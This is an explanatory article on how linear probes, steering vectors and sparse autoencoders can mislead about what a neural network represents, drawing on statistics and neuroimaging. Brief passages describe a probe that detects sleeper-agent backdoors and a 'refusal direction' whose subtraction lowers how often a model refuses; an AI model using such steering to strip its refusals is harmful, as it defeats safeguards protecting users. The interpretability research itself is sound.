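# When linear probes, steering vectors and sparse features mislead about what a neural network represents

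## Linear readouts and the claims made from them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Many of its methods are linear: they compute a weighted sum of the network's internal values or add a fixed vector to them. Researchers have used these methods to try to find out whether a language model's internal state differs between true and false statements, and to make a model refuse more or fewer requests. The methods need little computation and often work, but it is harder to tell what the fitted weights mean. Statisticians, epidemiologists and econometricians have long warned that people misread such weights in a few predictable ways, and many of their warnings also apply to neural networks.

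### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of usually several thousand numbers, called the activation and written h below. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes h in a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, as a running total of the vector first assigned to the token and everything each layer's blocks have added since.

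A direction is a vector in the same space whose length is ignored. The dot product w·h measures how far an activation h extends along a direction w, and is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. Researchers look at directions because the individual entries of the running total have no special role. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the network's weights to match, and get the same computation.

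The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, so an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The strong version covers every concept a network uses, while the weak version covers only some.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method but don't test it. The strong version, that all concepts are represented linearly, is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are, is hard to refute because a defender can always exclude any concept that fails. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name one model, layer, property and dataset. The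 choice of property alone can determine whether a claim holds. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts distinguished black stones from white ones with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### The three tools

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a property from activations:

ŷ = σ(w·h + c)

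Here w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, c is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations, and fits w and c to make the prediction errors small, leaving the network unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reported that classes became easier to separate linearly with each deeper layer.

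The mean difference needs no fitting beyond two averages:

Δ = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent)

Researchers can use the difference in means, Δ, as a steering vector by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the network runs, so that h becomes h + αΔ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that several well-known steering methods use this vector up to scale. One example is the refusal direction, which is the average activation on requests that a model refuses minus the average on requests that it answers. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses.

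Mean differences can serve as probes, and probe weights as steering vectors. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. MacDiarmid's team took the mean difference between a "yes" and a "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and scored new inputs by their dot product with it. A randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 per cent of the time. People also steer with the weights of trained probes, though Sadeghi and Becker found in three models that the best direction for probing was not the best for steering.

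A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, works without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, where z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each strength zᵢ is zero or positive. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣᵢ|zᵢ|. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most strengths to zero. Designers usually fix the length of every dᵢ at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Each dictionary entry, with its strength and direction, is called a latent. Researchers name latents after training by looking at the inputs on which they are active. The best-known example is a latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing its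 strength made the model write about the bridge.

### Decodable, encoded, used

People tend to make three different claims about a property from one good result with any of these tools. A property is *decodable* if some readout can predict it from the activations. It is *encoded* if changing the property and nothing else would change the activations. It is *used* if the network's output depends on that change in the activations.

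A property can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't encode it or use it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that works by picking up word frequency, which differs between parts of speech. The probe's success shows that part of speech is decodable, but not that the network encodes it. A property can also be encoded but unused, if it remains in the activations as a leftover from earlier processing. According to Belinkov, early probing work largely assumed that a network uses what a probe finds.

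A linear probe may fail to recover a feature that the activation encodes. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors) from linear accessibility (a dot product recovers each feature's value), and prove that linear accessibility is the stronger requirement. When k features are active at once, the number of entries the activation needs grows roughly with k if any readout is allowed, and roughly with k² if the readout must be linear.

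*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, as they counted the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' patches influenced the network's answer, although a probe could read the count there only weakly. In the final layers, a probe read the count from those patches accurately, but they no longer influenced the answer. The final-layer result shows that a probe can decode information from activations that the network does not use to produce its answer. The middle-layer result is not evidence that a network can use information it does not encode. Those patches may well encode the presence of an object, which the network needs in order to count, without encoding the total, in which case the probe tested for the wrong property.

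How much the gap matters depends on the purpose. An alarm for sleeper agents only has to go off at the right times, so decodability is enough as long as the inputs resemble those used to test it. Explaining a model's behavior requires more evidence, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Position* with the example of refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activations changes the refusals, that supports a causal claim for the prompts and the change that the experimenters tried. It doesn't establish that they have found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would have the same effect on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals).

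### What a coefficient means

A linear probe is a regression, and its weights are regression coefficients. In the equation

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + error

the coefficient β₁ is the expected change in the outcome Y when the predictor X₁ rises by one unit and the other predictors stay fixed. The last condition does most of the work. Suppose someone predicts the price of flats from their floor area and their number of rooms. Flats with more rooms cost more, on the whole. Yet the coefficient on rooms may be negative, because at a fixed floor area an extra room means smaller rooms.

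*Revealing Facts and Avoiding Biases*, a review of common errors in epidemiology, gives an equivalent definition of β₂ that shows what the fit does when two predictors are correlated, as rooms and area are. β₂ is the slope from regressing the residual of Y on the residual of X₂, where each residual is the part that X₁ does not predict. A coefficient therefore describes what a predictor adds to the others, and it can differ in size and even in sign from the relation between that predictor and the outcome alone. The entries of an activation are correlated, often strongly, so neither a large probe weight on an entry nor one near zero shows whether that entry varies with the property.

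The word "change" can also mislead. A coefficient fitted to observational data compares different flats, and it doesn't necessarily predict what would happen to one flat if its owner put up a wall. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* distinguishes predictors whose values an experimenter has set from predictors that were only observed. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in a fitted model as an effect. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the example of a model built to estimate how chemotherapy affects the risk of blood clots. Its estimate for chemotherapy may be usable if its causal assumptions hold, but the coefficients on its other variables can't be read as effects except in very restrictive circumstances. A probe has thousands of coefficients and isn't designed to estimate the effect of any particular one.

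### Causes, effects and the direction of prediction

Different causal arrangements can produce the same coefficient. Three basic shapes cover most of the ways three variables can be related, and they differ in what happens when an analyst *conditions* on the middle variable, either by looking only at cases where it has a given value or by including it in the regression.

- **Common cause**, X ← Z → Y. Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and the number of people who swim. The two go together, and among equally hot days the association disappears.
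- **Chain**, X → Z → Y. Rain wets the road and the wet road lengthens braking distances. Rain and braking distance go together, but once one knows how wet the road is, the rain adds nothing.
- **Common effect**, or collider, X → Z ← Y. Here X and Y start out unrelated, and conditioning on Z makes them appear related.

The common effect is the causal structure that surprises people, because selecting on it can make independent causes correlated. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections are independent in the population. Among the clinic's patients they are not, because a patient without an ear infection must have come for some other reason, and is more likely to have a throat infection. Selecting inputs for a probing dataset can likewise correlate properties that are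 otherwise independent.

It also matters whether a readout predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. Neuroscientists faced this problem with brain recordings, and *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) gives rules for what each kind of model can show about causes. An encoding model predicts the brain state from an experimental condition, and a decoding model predicts the condition from the brain state. The condition may be a stimulus, which comes before the brain state, or a response, which comes after it.

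Probes are decoding models, and their weights mean different things depending on whether the label describes something that came before or after the activation, even though the formula is the same. A probe for a property of the input, such as the language of a prompt, predicts a cause from its effects. When the label is what the network goes on to do, such as refusing, the probe predicts an effect from earlier states.

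If a probe decodes a property that changes X₁, which in turn changes X₂, then X₂ adds no information about the property once X₁ is known. An ideal decoder therefore gives X₂ no weight, even though the property affects it. A decoder may also put weight on a variable that the property doesn't affect. When a probe predicts later behaviour, such as refusal, the two may share a common cause. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept in earlier layers might affect both the activations under study and the refusals, in which case the activations would predict refusal without causing it.

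Weichwald and colleagues concluded that only encoding models of responses to a stimulus support unambiguous causal statements on their own. The experimenter can randomise the stimulus, which rules out a common cause of stimulus and brain state. A simulation in *The right tool for the right question* (2017) supported this conclusion. The mean difference is an encoding analysis of this type because it compares average activations between two conditions. It therefore gives better evidence than the probe about how a property affects the activations, but only if the conditions are randomised. Someone who collects harmful requests from one source and harmless ones from another has not randomised them, and the two sets will differ in more than harm.

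### Two properties in one activation

A small model is enough to make these distinctions exact. It keeps the weighted sum of Garg and colleagues, singles out two features and treats the rest as noise:

h = a·t + b·g + noise

Here t is the labelled property and g is a second property. Each is +1 or −1, and both values are equally common. The vectors a and b are the directions in which t and g, respectively, move the activation. The noise has mean zero and is unrelated to t and g, though it may be larger in some directions than in others. The correlation between t and g is ρ, so they agree on a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of inputs.

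To have a case in mind, let t = +1 when a request is harmful and g = +1 when it mentions a weapon. A question about medieval swords has g = +1 and t = −1; a request for a phishing email has them the other way round. With activations of only two entries, a = (2, 0), b = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.8, the four kinds of request look like this:

| Harmful (t) | Mentions a weapon (g) | Share of requests | Average activation |
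|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | (3, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | (1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | (−3, −1) |

In these terms, t is encoded if a is not zero. It is decodable if w·h predicts t well for some w. This can happen without encoding, because even if a were zero, a probe that recovered g perfectly would still predict t correctly in 90 per cent of cases. Suppose the later layers receive the activation through a weight vector u, so that the output depends on u·h. The network then uses t if u·a is not zero, which is not equivalent to t being encoded or decodable.

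A faithful readout of t would return a, up to its length. By the definition of a coefficient, with the activation h as the outcome, this is the direction in which h moves when t changes and g is held fixed. In the table, going from harmless to harmful requests that mention a weapon moves the average activation from (−1, 1) to (3, 1), a step of (4, 0), or 2a. The step is the same for requests that don't mention one. A comparison that let g change along with t would give a different result. A probe with excellent accuracy may also give a different result, because the weights that best predict t (the filter) need not point along a (the pattern).

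## What a probe's accuracy shows

The direction of a probe's weights matters only if the probe has found something in the network, and the usual evidence for that is high accuracy on held-out data. But a probe can score well on a property that the network never learned. For example, many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell which word an activation belongs to can memorise an answer for each word. A nonlinear probe with enough weights can also compute a property that the network doesn't, using whatever information about the text remains in the activations. Even a network with random weights retains a good deal of that information, because multiplying a vector by a random matrix scrambles it but rarely makes two different inputs indistinguishable.

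### Memorised words

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained language models with an untrained one. All were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network common before transformers. A probe with one hidden layer used a model's activations to predict each word's part of speech (45 tags) and its "supertag", a much finer label for its role in the sentence (1,327 tags). With all the labelled sentences as training data, the probe on the best trained model beat the probe on the untrained one by only 3 percentage points on part of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1 per cent of the sentences, the probe on the untrained model did worse than the probe on any trained model, and worse than a baseline that ignores the network and gives each word its most frequent tag.

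Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on enough examples identifies the neighbouring words and memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation. These probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part of speech, a control task works as follows:

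1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

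The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and having stored its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so memorising pays off. Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
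| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probes scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than twenty points higher on the meaningless one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The linear probe did best, but it still got 71 per cent of the random tags right, so keeping a probe linear reduces memorisation but does not prevent it.

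Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, it was nearly as accurate as on the second layer (96.3 per cent) but much less selective (20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network computed.

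Selectivity is harder to interpret if the control score depends partly on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that only the probe affects the control score, and found that the score dropped substantially on a randomly initialised model. Selectivity therefore compares how easily a probe can read the property from the activations with how easily it can read the word.

Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the true labels minus its accuracy on random labels tied to words, can be negative for a property that a network is plainly learning. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes at 19 points during the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. For two syntactic properties, a word's depth in the parse tree and its distance from the word it depends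 on, selectivity was below zero throughout because the random labels were easier to decode than the true ones. It still rose steadily as the models trained. For many of the other properties, accuracy on the random labels hardly changed, so the selectivity curve was almost the raw accuracy curve shifted downwards.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much work it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels well, she can use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob also needs the probe, which takes bits to send. The description length is the total number of bits for the compressed labels and the probe.

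One way to calculate it is the online code. Alice sends a first small block of labels uncompressed. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with the blocks growing from 0.1 per cent of the data to half of it:

L = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

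Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels. The fewer examples a probe needs to learn the property, the shorter the code. The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and weights that have to be precise need more bits.

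Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with the large two-layer probe. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context enters, the probe scored 93.7 per cent on the real tags and 96.3 per cent on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors represent the random tags better. The description length, measured with the variational code, was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. On the first layer above the word vectors, it was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs tested on the word vectors, and description length did so for none.

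Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, while description length, measured with an online code, grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

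### The input already holds the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole enterprise. If probing is supposed to find out how much information activations contain about a property T, the natural measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

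A network computes its activations from the sentence S by a fixed function f. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function can't add information about a property T of the sentence, such as its syntax, so I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption when each activation has hundreds of real-valued entries, then another function could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. The same inequality then gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; f(S)), so the two quantities are equal. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax, or anything else, as the sentence did, whether or not the network has been trained.

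Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is no difference between a probe that extracts a property and a probe that learns the task. A better probe gives a better estimate of how much information the representation contains about the property, so they recommended using the best probe available, however complex. They also criticised control tasks, which are best solved by a lookup table that stores each word's tag. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

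They also estimated how much information BERT, a transformer from 2018, adds to an alternative baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For part of speech, the estimate was higher with BERT in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, it was higher in all eleven, by at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty. The true gain cannot be negative, but some of the part-of-speech estimates were, because the probes could not learn from a limited dataset to extract everything the activations contained.

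That failure also shows the limits of the objection. The theorem assumes an ideal decoder with unlimited data. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original but is much harder to use. A network's later layers are not ideal decoders either, and they can use a property that a weighted sum can recover more readily than a scrambled one. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that probing research study ease of extraction, which they thought nobody had yet defined well. Description length is one measure of it, and the linear accessibility of Garg and colleagues is a stricter one. The theorem therefore rules out the claim that a probe has discovered information in a network that the text lacked, but not the more modest claim that the network has made the information easy to read.

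### Baselines in current use

To support even the modest claim, one has to show that training the network made the property easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained networks into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found that a dead salmon responded to photographs of people. The test fits the same probe to B copies of the network with fresh random weights and counts how many do at least as well as the real one:

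p = (1 + number of random copies that do as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to probes that used BERT's activations, averaged over the text, to predict whether a film review was positive. Every layer easily beat guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random copies. This is probably because an average of random word vectors still reflects which words a review contains, and a word like "dreadful" suggests a negative review. Beating chance was therefore very little evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The result isn't good evidence that BERT lacks such a representation either, since the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and the later layers were starting to do better than the copies. For part of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

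What a random baseline measures depends on which parts of the model are randomised. A third experiment in the same paper used a small Pythia model's representations of place names to predict latitude and longitude. Its baseline kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while passing them through the trained layers raised it by a small but statistically clear amount. Most of the information behind the apparent map was therefore already in the word vectors.

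In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) call a decodable property emergent only if it can be decoded better from the trained network than from a random one of the same design. They trained four small language models on Wikipedia text and tested whether a linear readout could find who did what to whom in a sentence. On a scale where 100 is perfect, random networks scored 24 to 26, trained ones 36 to 45, and networks retrained for the task 45 to 66. The readout could also adjust the word vectors in both the random and trained networks, so the gap of 12 to 19 points between those two groups came from what the layers had learned.

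Searches for meaningful entries in the activations of current models also score above chance when the models' weights are random. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights, where chance is 0.5. It attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between the input vectors that remain after the random weights are applied.

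Control tasks are still common, and a good one randomises labels over whatever the probe could memorise, which may not be words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control therefore gave each position its own random label. A second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between activations and labels.

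Some controls give clear results. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), networks learned to track whether a sequence had an odd or even count. Probes for the answer reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, while control probes stayed at 50. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a control to reject six apparent successes. Nonlinear probes had included an object's correct colour in their top ten guesses more than 82 per cent of the time, but they were relying on how common each colour was in the data.

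Other controls are weaker than they look. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each of 191 questions about images a random answer letter and tested the probes by cross-validation. No question appeared in both the training and the test data, so memorising the random letters could not help, and even a very large probe would score near chance on the control. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real answers minus accuracy on the control, therefore measured only accuracy above chance. The real answers were also unevenly spread over the four letters, while the random ones were drawn evenly, so a probe that always guessed the most common letter would show about 12 points of selectivity. The paper found more than 25 points at one position in the network and under 10 at another. The first result is too large to be explained by such guessing, but the second is not evidence of any signal.

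A probe should also beat a classifier given only the text. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires this as well as a comparison with random labels, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier given only short strings of characters. This baseline can be high. When Wang and colleagues probed for whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, the last word before the verb predicted the answer 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for always guessing the more common form.

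### What remains open after a passed control

Suppose a linear probe is more accurate than three baselines: the same probe on an untrained network, a classifier that sees only the text, and a probe trained on a control task that it could solve by memorising. Then the property is easy to decode from this network at this layer, and training helped make it so. Barez and colleagues go further and take high selectivity, meaning accuracy well above that on the control task, to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property.

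In the two-property model, a probe can have high selectivity for a property that the network doesn't encode. When the activations don't respond to harm at all, a probe that reads mentions of weapons still predicts harm with 90 per cent accuracy. It gets 50 per cent on random labels for new requests, so its selectivity is 40 points. If recognising weapons takes training, a probe on an untrained network would not match this accuracy.

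A high score also doesn't show how much a property shapes the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) decoded the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, and points out that this doesn't imply the speaker matters more to the representation. Nor do these baselines show whether the network uses the property, because none of them involves the later layers. The object counts that a probe could read in the last layers of a vision transformer might have passed every baseline, even though they no longer affected the answer there.

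A probe's accuracy also doesn't determine its direction. The weight vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1) all give positive sums for the average activations of both harmful kinds of request in the table, and negative sums for both harmless kinds. If there is little noise, all three classify nearly every request correctly, although only (1, 0) points along a.

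## Why the best detector need not point along the feature

Once the activations are noisy, the weight vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1) no longer classify requests equally well, and one direction does better than all others. That direction usually isn't a, the direction in which harm moves the activations, because a detector also gains accuracy by cancelling noise, and the weights that cancel noise may have little to do with the property being detected. Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as maps of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the problem using an example small enough to work out by hand.

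### A channel with no signal and the larger weight

Two channels, x₁ and x₂, record brain activity while a person imagines moving the left or the right hand. The average recording is (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only the first channel differs between them. Around these averages, the recordings scatter with the same covariance in both conditions:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
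| x₁ | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| x₂ | −0.30 | 0.15 |

The noise has variance 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, and it tends to push the two channels in opposite directions.

The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), which gives the channel without signal twice the weight of the other. The averages of channel 1 in the two conditions are 3 apart, and if the noise is normally distributed, a threshold at zero on this channel alone classifies 93 per cent of recordings correctly. Channel 2 is useless alone because it averages zero in both conditions, but it picks up some of the same noise as channel 1. Regressing the noise in channel 1 on channel 2 gives a slope of −0.30/0.15 = −2. When channel 2 reads 0.1, the noise in channel 1 is about −0.2 on average, and adding 2x₂ removes it. The averages of x₁ + 2x₂ are still 3 apart, but the noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42 and accuracy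 rises to 99 per cent.

For any two channels of which only the first carries signal, the same reasoning gives

w₂/w₁ = −Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₂)

where the covariance and variance are those of the noise. The size of the signal doesn't appear in the formula. Channel 2 gets a large weight here because its noise is small and has to be doubled to match its counterpart in channel 1.

Statisticians use the term suppressor for a variable that carries no information about the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. In the simplest case, x₁ = s + d and the suppressor is x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) then recover s exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model predicts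 the disease better if it compares each patient's blood pressure with what is normal at that age, so it needs a weight on age. Suppressors can also be earlier measurements of the same thing. Haufe and colleagues mention classifiers that detect the brain's response to a stimulus by subtracting the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. Someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

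One can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a channel with zero weight carries no information about the feature. Suppose the averages in channel 2 also differed, by −0.88. A detector using only channel 2 would then classify 87 per cent of recordings correctly, but the best detector using both channels would give channel 2 zero weight, because it would add no information to channel 1.

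### The discriminant and its pattern

The general rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let Δ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance of the noise within each class. A good weight vector w puts the class averages far apart compared with the noise along w, so it should maximise

(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of Δ. The length of w doesn't matter, so

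w = Σ⁻¹Δ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with covariance Σ and are equally common, no classifier of any kind makes fewer errors. Haufe and colleagues call w a *filter*, and they call the direction in which activity moves with the signal a *pattern*. For the discriminant, multiplying by the covariance turns the filter back into the pattern, because ΣΣ⁻¹Δ = Δ. In the example,

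Σ(1, 2) = (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0)

which is proportional to (1, 0) and correctly gives channel 2 nothing.

For any linear readout with score w·h, the transform is

pattern = Cov(h)w / Var(w·h)

which is what one gets by regressing each entry of h on the score. Cov(h) is the covariance of all the data, with both classes pooled. Pooling adds a multiple of ΔΔᵀ to Σ, and since ΔΔᵀw is also a multiple of Δ, the discriminant's pattern is still the mean difference.

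One could have computed Δ, the difference in class means, without training a probe. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that for least-squares decoders, including the discriminant, the pattern is no more informative than a comparison of each channel's averages. The transform is more useful for a readout found without labels. It needs some care with penalised probes, because a heavy penalty on the squared weights pulls the filter towards Δ itself. The pattern then becomes Cov(h)Δ, which leans towards the directions that vary most. In the example, that pattern is proportional to (1, −0.09), slightly worse than the untransformed weights.

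The transform still helps a great deal when penalties are moderate. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each, in which 10 per cent of the recording was signal, 60 per cent came from a distractor that partly overlapped with it, and 30 per cent was noise. The weights of a logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. After the transform, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. All three kinds of filter had large weights in a region without signal, and these weights were stable enough across datasets to pass a significance test. Sparsity does not prevent this, because the best sparse predictor may still need the suppressor, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out.

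Electrical activity at one spot in the brain spreads to the scalp in a known way, so the pattern of a single source should have a recognisable shape. Haufe and colleagues used this to check real recordings from a man resting in a parked car. They extracted five rhythms and tested how well a single source could explain each rhythm's pattern and filter. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

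### How much it matters in practice

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that these examples were special cases with weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes inside a resting patient's skull, divided them into imaginary trials of two conditions, and added an artificial signal to some channels in one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that carried it, then trained a support vector machine and a sparse classifier that selects whole channels.

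Channels without signal received high weights mainly when the signal was weak, and in most settings they rarely ranked among the top ten. The mean cosine between the support vector machine's weights and the added signal was 0.66, or 0.84 after averaging over time within each channel. Testing each channel separately also gave false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, although it is hard to know when.

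The formula for the discriminant helps explain the disagreement. Doubling Δ doubles w but leaves its direction unchanged, so in the two-channel example the useless channel would keep its double weight however strong the signal became. The direction a support vector machine finds does depend on signal strength, because the method maximizes the gap between the nearest training examples of the two classes. When the classes are far apart compared with the noise, the line joining those examples runs almost along the mean difference, and cancelling noise helps little. The experiment also had only 116 trials with about 38,000 numbers in each, far too few to estimate the covariance needed for precise cancellation.

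Whether the discriminant points along the feature depends on how the noise is correlated. If the noise is uncorrelated across channels, each weight is that channel's mean difference divided by its noise variance. Channels without signal then get zero weight, although the other weights may still be in the wrong proportions. The discriminant points exactly along the mean difference only when noise in that direction is uncorrelated with noise at right angles to it. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda show that misleading weights are not inevitable, but they say they did not vary the correlation between channels, so their result doesn't show when to expect such weights.

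In a language model, "noise" includes every other feature that differs between inputs, and these features may not move the activations at right angles to the one under study. One can check by computing the angle between a probe's weights and the mean difference on the same data, which is 63 degrees in the two-channel example.

### Truth directions in language models

Marks and Tegmark (2023) met this problem in *The Geometry of Truth* when they looked for a direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones in the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular. Even if the second feature is equally common among true and false statements, the direction that logistic regression finds will tilt away from the truth direction,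 because tilting reduces interference from the second feature.

The two-property model shows the size of the tilt. Let harm and mentions of weapons be uncorrelated (ρ = 0), with a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 1) as before:

| Request | Average activation | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, mentions a weapon | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful, no weapon | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless, mentions a weapon | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 |
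| Harmless, no weapon | (−3, −1) | −3 | −2 |

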